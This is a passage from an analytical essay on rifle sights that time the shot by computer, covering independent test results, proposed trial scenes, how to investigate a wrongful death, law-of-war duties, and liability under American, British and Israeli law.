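An army may have good reason to keep a sight's test scores secret, since an enemy could use information about its maximum range or weak points, but it can still show the scores to an independent approving officer. If that officer sees only a list of exercises and satisfied users, he or she has no better evidence for approving the sight than a sales brochure would give.

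These accounts also contain no complaints from soldiers about SMASH, but they mostly quote company representatives and military spokesmen, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of what users think. An army should collect complaints anonymously and ask specifically about blocked shots, because a soldier may blame his own clumsiness when the sight blocks a shot.

### The XM157: what independent testing found

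The US Army's XM157 sight, now called the M157, has undergone more open scrutiny. It has a laser rangefinder, weather sensors and a ballistic computer, and it displays an aim point but does not withhold fire. According to Cox, Smart Shooter competed to supply the Army's new sight, offering technology similar to SMASH. The Army chose Vortex Optics.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on such programmes to Congress. According to its *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, the Army's 2023 tests had separate stages for collecting soldiers' opinions, checking that the sight met its contract and testing production models. DOT&E still considered the data insufficient to judge whether the weapons and sight were effective in use.

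Soldiers then used the equipment in an operational demonstration in October 2023. DOT&E reported the following year that they rated the sight's usability "below average/failing" and that the rifle with the sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not separate the sight's failures from the rifle's. The Army approved an urgent release of the sight in March 2024, two months before DOT&E issued the classified report.

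The word "low" leaves a buyer guessing. If critical failures occur at random, the chance of completing the mission depends on the average time *T* between them:

chance of no critical failure = exp(−72/T)

A 50% chance requires an average of 104 hours between failures, and a 90% chance requires 683. Anyone who writes a requirement for an interlock sight should state such a figure and count a trigger that stays blocked as a critical failure.

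The Army made technical improvements, but problems remained in later tests, which DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) covers. Most of the M250 automatic rifles fitted with the sight did not hold their zero during an operational assessment or an airborne test, and complaints about ergonomics persisted. DOT&E also found that individual soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and could engage targets at longer distances. It ended its oversight of operational testing in July 2025 because that testing was complete, but still called for better reliability and safety.

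These results show that a sight can go through contract tests and still frustrate its users. They do not transfer directly to SMASH, which has different hardware and usually sits on a lighter rifle, but losing zero would be at least as serious in a sight with an interlock.

### Restricting use and testing again

An army facing drone attacks may not be able to wait for 30,000 trials. It can issue the sight earlier if it limits soldiers to the uses it has tested. Good results against drones in open sky justify approving the sight only for that use, out to the longest range tested. If only 300 crossings have been successful, the rules can forbid locking onto a person while others are moving nearby.

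A provisional approval should name the software version and the permitted targets, ranges, backgrounds and modes. It should expire on a set date, so that someone has to examine the new evidence. MIL-STD-882E requires the programme office to keep tracking hazards after soldiers receive a system, and the responsible authority has to accept the risk again if it proves higher than expected.

A successful trial applies only to the software version that was tested. An update that improves the tracking of small drones may also change how the sight tracks two people crossing paths, and a new setting for the hit window can change the rates of both kinds of error. Units should therefore not install updates until the testers have approved them.

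Repeating every trial with soldiers would be slow, but testers can record the scenes once and replay them to each new version of the software. A set of 30,000 ten-second scenes would take 83 hours to run on one sight, or about ten and a half hours on eight. The testers should keep some of the scenes secret from the maker, who might otherwise tune the software to them. A recording doesn't change when a soldier moves the rifle, so it tests only the tracker, and each update still needs some trials with soldiers and some live fire.

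### A checklist of trial scenes

For scenes with people, testers should use a simulator or a dummy rifle that cannot fire but records the moment of release. Live-fire tests should use mannequins on rails instead. Soldiers should not know which scene comes next, and some should be tired, cold or wearing gloves. The fastest scenes can follow exercises described by the U.S. Marine Corps, in which Marines engaged simulated enemy drones as close as 20 metres. The drones flew at over 90 miles per hour (40 metres per second), fast enough to cover 20 metres in half a second.

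The time limits in this table are illustrative, and each army should set its own.

| Scene | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing people | Two people in similar clothes pass each other while the sight is locked on one | A release while the lock is on the other |
| Cover | The target goes behind a wall and someone else comes out | The lock passes to the second person |
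| Surrender | The target drops his weapon and raises his hands while the soldier holds the trigger | A shot more than one second later |
| Bystander in the line of fire | A mannequin moves in front of the aim mark but does not hide the target | A shot while the mannequin is there |
| Smoke, glare and dusk | Visibility worsens after the lock | A release after the box has slipped off the target |
| Drone above a street | A drone flies low in front of vehicles and mannequins | The lock moves to something on the ground |
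| Birds and friendly drones | Both appear among hostile drones | A soldier locks one and presses the trigger |
| Fast drone | A drone approaches from different distances at 40 metres per second | No shot before it reaches the minimum safe distance |
| Sudden close threat | A gunman appears a few metres away while the soldier is tracking something else | No shot within one second of pressing the trigger |
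| Partly hidden enemy | Only a head and a rifle show above a wall | No shot, with or without a lock, before the enemy ducks |
| Dead battery | Power fails before the lock, during it and while the soldier holds the trigger | The rifle stays blocked after the soldier lets go and presses again, or fires when the power fails |
| Frozen computer | The software stops while the battery still has charge | The override does not work |
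| Knock or parachute drop | Testers compare the zero before and after | The shots shift by more than the permitted amount |
| Wrong mode or ammunition setting | An instructor changes the setting without telling the soldier | The soldier fires without noticing |

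## Investigating a wrongful death and deciding who answers for it

No public report in English or Hebrew appears to attribute a particular death to a sight that withholds fire. This absence is only weak evidence that no such death has happened, because soldiers carry these sights in wars that kill many people, and published inquiries rarely identify the rifle's sight.

### The public record

Israeli forces have used the technology in combat the longest. Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against companies it links to the Israeli occupation, writes that the army began issuing the sight to infantry brigades in 2018, during the protests at the Gaza barrier, and ordered 2,250 of them for delivery by 2020. Egozi's *IDF employs Smartshooter SMASH for precision targeting* cites the Israeli military's statement that infantry units in Gaza use the sight widely. In 2026 the army sent hundreds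 more to Lebanon, according to Israel National News' *The IDF's new anti-drone weapon*. None of these accounts names anyone killed with the sight. In Dawn's *‘Worst possible situation’* (2024), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch blames new military technology for some of the deaths in Gaza, but her remark is general.

In February 2026 an Israeli sniper in Khan Younis mistook Staff Sergeant Ofri Yafe for a militant and killed him. Ynet's *IDF probe finds serious failures in fatal friendly fire incident in Gaza* describes findings about poor briefings and missing approvals to fire, but it does not describe the sight on the sniper's rifle, so readers cannot tell whether a computer timed the shot.

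Armies may not know whether AI contributed to a death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student killed by an American air strike in Iraq in 2024. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes an official had described as AI-assisted. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target. If investigators don't ask about the equipment, no deaths will be attributed to it, even if it contributed to some.

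Incident databases don't fill this gap. OECD's *British Army Deploys AI-Enabled SMASH Tech to Target Drones* (2024) records the issuing of the sight to paratroopers as an "AI incident", although nobody was hurt. The site's AI-generated explanations are also inconsistent, since one classes the same event as a hazard, not an incident.

Deaths from false blocks are even harder to identify. The enemy fires the fatal bullet, so an inquiry has no obvious reason to examine the rifle of a comrade who failed to fire.

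### Evidence to secure

The investigator needs to know whom the soldier locked onto, whom the sight was tracking when it let the rifle fire, and what the soldier could see in between. Witnesses can rarely distinguish events a fraction of a second apart, so the best evidence is the data recorded by the sight, if it records any.

| Evidence | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Video with the box and aim mark | Whether the lock stayed on the same person |
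| Times of lock, trigger press, release and letting go | How long the soldier had to stop the shot |
| Aim mark and computed aim point at release | Whether the computer predicted a hit |
| Mode and hit-window setting | Whether the interlock was on, and how strict it was |
| Software version and update history | Whether testers had approved this version |
| Range, ammunition and wind settings | Whether the prediction used the right numbers |
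| Alignment record and a check of the zero | Whether the barrel pointed where the computer assumed |
| Battery and fault records | Whether the trigger could have stayed blocked or come free by itself |
| Data received from other sensors or soldiers | Who first pointed out the target |

It is unclear how much of this a SMASH sight stores. Smart Shooter's list of functions for the SMASH 3000's computer includes locking and tracking, a continuously updated firing zone, a choice of ballistics and future software upgrades, but no log of shots. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter aims to shoot Hezbollah drones out of the sky* quotes the company's head of product, Shir Ahuvia, as saying that when the company sees a new threat, "we record images and take it to our R&D teams". Someone therefore records images for development, but the quote doesn't establish whether every soldier's sight keeps them,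 for how long, or whether the army or the company can delete them. The buyer should settle these points in the contract, along with the right to read the raw data without the maker's help.

Even a complete video may differ from what the soldier saw. In the SMASH 3000's day mode, he sees the scene through glass with markers projected onto it, while in night mode he watches a video display. In daytime, the sight's camera could record a clear figure when the soldier had sun in his eyes. Investigators should look through the same sight at the same place and time of day. They should also test the soldier's eyesight. After a guardsman mistook Sergeant Gavin Hillier for a target and shot him in a 2021 exercise in Wales, the inquiry found that the guardsman was not wearing prescription lenses, as The Independent's *Army sergeant died after being shot by soldier with ‘poor eyesight’* reports.

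Investigators also need to check the timing of recordings. A video at 30 frames a second can time a lock's movement to within about 0.03 seconds. A bystander's phone 100 metres from the rifle records the muzzle blast about 0.3 seconds late, because sound travels at roughly 340 metres per second. An investigator who matches the two recordings by sound without correcting for this delay could wrongly conclude that the soldier had time to stop.

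Investigators should remove the sight from service at once, copy its memory before anyone installs an update or fires test shots, and record the position of every switch. The maker's engineers may be the only people who can decode the data, but they should work on a copy with an independent expert present, because their employer may be held responsible for the death. The army has a similar conflict of interest. Hathaway and Khan list inadequate video, incomplete strike logs and units that investigate themselves among the failings of American inquiries. After a 2019 air strike in Baghuz, Syria, the ground unit that had called for the strike also assessed the civilian casualties.

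A good log might also identify which rifle fired. *Investigating the Death of Shireen Abu Akleh* (Cohen, 2022) describes how the journalist was shot dead in the West Bank on 11 May 2022, and how the Israeli military accepted only in September that one of its soldiers had probably killed her. Release times from every rifle in a unit would narrow such a search, if the sights also recorded shots in free fire.

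### Duties under the law of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 50 requires a soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. Under the principle of proportionality, the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

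Britain, Germany and Australia are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, though both accept that distinction and proportionality bind them as customary law.

An interlock does not check who the target is, so a soldier cannot meet the duty to verify the target by waiting for the interlock to allow the shot. The wait also makes the duty to stop matter more in practice, because the soldier has to let go of the trigger if the targeted man surrenders before the rifle fires.

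Killing a civilian on purpose is a war crime. According to Hathaway and Khan, a mistake can be one too. They show that several international courts have found criminal intent where the accused was reckless, meaning roughly that he knew of a serious risk and accepted it. The courts have been inconsistent, and prosecutors have to prove what the soldier was thinking. Armies can still discipline people when they find no crime. The United States disciplined 16 service members after its aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

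### The legal review

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A rifle with an interlock would probably pass legal review, because the sight doesn't make the bullet more injurious and soldiers can aim the rifle at a particular person. Assessing the circumstances in which it will be used is harder. A lawyer who has seen tests only against drones in open sky has no basis for clearing the sight for use against people in a crowd. The lawyer needs trial results on crossing pedestrians as much as the engineers do, since a tracker that often switched to bystanders would make it difficult to direct the shot at a lawful target.

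The review should also cover each mode and each update that changes how the sight selects or follows a target. For example, suppressive fire without a lock raises different questions from a single shot at a person the soldier has identified. States don't have to publish their reviews, but an investigator should ask for the review and check whether it covered the mode and software in use when the person died.

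### Directive 3000.09

The original 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) analyse that edition in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. They distinguish a weapon's targeting function from its trigger function, and a machine can perform one without the other. On a SMASH rifle, the soldier does the targeting, and the soldier and the computer both control the trigger.

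The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Both editions describe a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and both expressly include weapons that automate the "timing of when to fire". SMASH's normal sequence fits that description. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before issue. A semi-autonomous sight does not need that approval, but it still needs testing and a legal review.

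One software setting could change whether the sight counts as autonomous. Ehrlich's patent claims a version that locks automatically onto the nearest object after each shot. Unless the soldier had already selected the whole group, the computer would be selecting the next person, and the army would have to treat that mode as autonomous.

The directive also requires a weapon to end the engagement or request new human input when it cannot act as the operator intended. A sight whose lock has jumped meets this requirement only if its software detects the jump. An approving officer should therefore ask for evidence that the software can do this, and confirm that the 2023 edition of the directive is still in force.

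Governments have debated autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft text covers weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, so a sight that only times the shot would fall outside it. The results of the talks were due to go to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and legal advisers can find the outcome in the conference's final document. A decision to negotiate would not by itself create new duties, and any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

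### One death in three versions

Suppose a patrol in a village has come under fire. A soldier with an interlock sight sees a figure 120 metres away holding something long, and locks the sight onto the figure. The events and times below are invented.

| Time after the lock | The soldier locked a civilian | The lock jumped | The rifle stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The figure is a farmer with a pipe | The figure is a gunman | The figure is a gunman |
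| 0.8 s | The soldier presses the trigger | The soldier presses the trigger | The soldier presses the trigger |
| Before the death | At 1.4 s the farmer holds up the pipe in plain view | At 2.5 s a neighbour walks past the gunman and the box moves to her | At 2.0 s the soldier swings the rifle onto a second gunman 10 metres away, still pressing the trigger |
| The death | At 2.6 s the rifle fires and kills the farmer | At 2.6 s the rifle fires and kills the neighbour | At 2.9 s the second gunman kills a comrade |

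In the farmer's case, the sight worked as designed, so the outcome of the inquiry depends on what the soldier knew. If he had good reason to think the farmer was the gunman, he made an honest mistake and probably committed no crime. But the pipe was in plain view for 1.2 seconds before the shot. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable soldier, busy steering the rifle, would have recognised it as a pipe and released the trigger. If this soldier did recognise it and kept pressing the trigger, the case against him is far more serious.

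The commander answers for the briefing and the rules for opening fire. In the Khan Younis case, investigators found that officers had not stressed to the troops that the area was calm and under full military control, and an officer predicted that dismissals and reprimands would reach senior brigade commanders. In an earlier case, in the West Bank in June 2023, a commander fired into the air against orders. A soldier at a nearby guard post thought the shots came from two people getting into a car, and fired at the car. One of them was a two-year-old, Mohammed Tamimi, who died of his wounds. According to Daily Sabah, the military says the soldier followed orders. JTA's *Israeli officer censured over accidental shooting death of Palestinian toddler* reports that the army censured an officer and found "gaps in the command and control".

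The state is responsible under international law for what its soldiers do, and it owes compensation if the shooting broke the law of war. If the soldier took all feasible precautions and his mistake was reasonable, the shooting may not have broken that law, and the state would then have no duty to pay. The sight's maker has its strongest defense in this kind of case, because the shot hit the person the soldier selected. The family's lawyer could still look for advertising or training material that led soldiers to believe the sight checks who the target is.

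The box was on the neighbour for only 0.1 seconds, or three frames of video, before the rifle fired. Nobody can notice a change and release a trigger that fast, so the soldier did not, in any useful sense, choose to shoot her. He may still be at fault for starting the shot. If his orders forbade locking onto a person while others were walking nearby, and he could see her coming, he took the risk the order was meant to prevent.

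If there was no such order, the investigation turns to the commander and the people who approved the sight. It must establish whether trials had shown that the lock could jump when people cross, whether someone accepted that risk in writing, and whether the warning reached the patrol. Earlier reports of jumping locks would be especially damaging. Hathaway, the sole author of the article's part on reform, argues that states should have to correct systems that keep producing the same errors, because punishing individuals doesn't change the system.

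In this version, the maker has the most to explain. An investigator should ask whether its engineers knew about the fault, when they told the army, and whether an update had introduced it. Ahuvia's company presents its ability to change software quickly as an advantage, but each change makes it harder to establish which program was running.

An inquiry can find a technical cause without blaming anyone. In March 2026, Israeli artillery fire killed Ofer Moskovitz, an Israeli civilian, in the kibbutz Misgav Am. The chief of staff attributed the error to several factors, including "aspects of the fire calculation system", the terrain and a mistake in topographical calculations. Israel National News reports that the inquiry found no negligence and that the army responded with a stricter order on firing over civilian communities. The finding of no negligence may have been right, but if a similar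 inquiry found that a sight's lock had jumped to another target, the family would reasonably ask who had decided that the sight was safe to use.

**The comrade.** The law of war protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, so it barely covers a soldier whose own side failed to defend him. National law sets the duties here. The soldier with the blocked rifle is unlikely to be at fault unless he ignored a drill for dropping a lock. His commander may be at fault if the unit never practised that drill, or if it took the interlock into buildings where gunmen could appear at 10 metres. The state chose the sight and its override, and the maker designed both. The maker also has to explain any fault that kept the trigger blocked.

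The family must also show that the delay caused the death. An ordinary trigger would have fired at 2.0 seconds, 0.9 seconds before the comrade was hit. Most civil courts in Britain and the United States ask whether, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the delay. If tests suggest, for example, that the soldier would have stopped the gunman in 70% of such encounters with an ordinary sight, the family can probably prove causation. If the figure is 40%, the family probably can't, even if the sight was badly designed. Investigators should therefore reconstruct the encounter with an ordinary sight as well.

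### Claims in American courts

American law protects the government from most of these claims. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries that arise from activity incident to military service. One of the claims in that case concerned a soldier who died in a barracks fire, which his family blamed on an unsafe heating plant. If the comrade in the example was American, *Feres* would stop his family from suing the government, however defective the interlock was.

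Different exclusions in the Act bar claims by the farmer's and the neighbour's families. The Act excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments instead, but families cannot count on them. Al-Rawi's family told Airwars that it received a letter of condolence from the US military but no money.

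The families might then sue the maker. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
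- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Whether *Boyle* would protect the maker of a faulty interlock depends on who specified the feature that failed. If the army specified how the trigger must behave after a lock, the maker has a good defence. If the army bought a standard commercial sight by its model number, the defence is much weaker, because the Court said such a purchase shows no significant government interest in a particular feature. SMASH is on sale to many countries, so the contract documents would matter a great deal. *Boyle* would ordinarily not protect the maker of a sight whose blocking part sticks because of poor manufacture, since that sight does not conform to its specifications. It would ordinarily not protect the maker either if locks had jumped in its own tests and it had not told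 the army.

Combat can give the maker a broader defence. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that built the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims. It held that the exclusion for combatant activities applies even when the military hits the wrong target by mistake, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people the military directed force against. Under *Koohi*, the farmer's family would almost certainly lose. The neighbour's family could argue that nobody directed force at her, but the court's reasoning also covered unintended targets.

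*Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993) more closely resembles the comrade's death. An American aircraft fired a Maverick missile that killed US Marines in the 1991 Gulf War, and their families alleged that a manufacturing defect had sent it off course. A federal trial court in California dismissed the case. It extended the combat defence to claims by American service members and to manufacturing defects, and reasoned that a trial would intrude on military decisions and secrets. On that reasoning, the family might have no claim even if a badly made part had jammed the interlock.

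*Koohi* binds only federal courts in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, and other judges can decline to follow *Bentzlin*. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan had sued a contractor, accusing it of violating the military's instructions. A lawyer should read the Court's decision before relying on the combat defence.

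The combat defence does not cover an ordinary police siege. If the sight's lock jumped from a hostage-taker to a hostage during a siege and the shot killed the hostage, the family could bring a product claim against the maker under state law. Smart Shooter's *Special Forces* (2025) offers shooters "reassurance" about a target behind a human shield, and the family could use it as evidence of what the company led its customers to expect.

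### Claims in Britain and Israel

British soldiers and their families have a better chance against their own government. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) combined claims over deaths in Iraq. Some involved roadside bombs that had destroyed lightly protected Land Rovers. In others, one British tank had fired on another, and the claimants alleged that the ministry had failed to provide identification equipment and adequate recognition training.

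The ministry relied on combat immunity, which shields decisions in battle from negligence claims. The Supreme Court held by a majority that this immunity is narrow and does not automatically cover training and procurement decisions made far from the fighting. It let the claims go to trial without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent. The majority also warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

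A British family could therefore argue that the ministry bought a sight without a workable override or failed to train soldiers to use it. A claim that the soldier should have found the switch faster in the firefight would probably fail. *Smith* concerned British soldiers, so it helps the families of the farmer and the neighbour less.

Israel's Civil Wrongs (Liability of the State) Law of 1952 exempts the state from liability for acts of war by its armed forces, and parliament has since widened the definition of such acts to include many operations against terrorism. Another provision excludes most claims by residents of territory the government has declared hostile, including Gaza. The Supreme Court upheld that provision in 2022 in the case of a boy whom Israeli soldiers had shot there in 2014. The farmer's and the neighbour's families would thus be very unlikely to win against the state.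 The comrade's family would normally receive benefits under separate legislation instead of damages. The immunity for acts of war belongs to the state, and it is less certain that an Israeli court would extend similar protection to a manufacturer.

### Whether machine timing weakens the soldier's responsibility

On one view, the soldier is as responsible as he would be with an ordinary rifle, because he picks the person and can still release the trigger, and the computer affects only when the bullet leaves. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats who argued in UN talks that automation can be a way of carrying out a human judgement. The diplomats added that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations has control but exercises hardly any judgement. Similarly, a soldier who studies a gunman, locks the sight onto him and waits for a better shot has arguably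 exercised more judgement than one who fires in panic.

The opposing view is that responsibility for a killing depends on control over when it happens. The soldier commits to the shot before he knows when the rifle will fire, and the situation may change while he concentrates on aiming. The snipers who tested White Feather were reluctant to give up this control.

Critics of military AI often support this second view with evidence about systems that recommend targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) accept that decision-support systems can encourage people to defer to a machine and may weaken meaningful control, but argue that a criticism of one system does not automatically apply to another. SMASH does not tell the soldier that a person is hostile, so critics of machine timing need evidence about the wait and the soldier's divided attention, which armies can measure.

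The soldier is responsible for his choice of target even when the computer times the shot. The computer's timing reduces his responsibility only for changes that come too late for him to act on. If he needs 0.7 seconds (an illustrative figure) to recognise a change and release the trigger, it is fair to hold him responsible for not reacting to a pipe that was visible for 1.2 seconds, but not for a lock that jumped to another target 0.1 seconds before the shot. A simulator can measure this reaction time under stress, using scenes in which the target surrenders.

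Before an army issues the sight, it should decide who, other than the soldier, will answer for the last fraction of a second before the shot, when the computer controls the timing. Otherwise the soldier is the easiest person to blame, since he was there and pressed the trigger. The maker can blame him, and the ministry can blame the maker. The approval should name the officer who accepts the risk that the sight's lock will jump to another target, and it should set out what the maker must disclose. If the sight failed and someone was wrongly killed, that officer would have to explain to the family why the risk was acceptable, but would not automatically be guilty of a crime.
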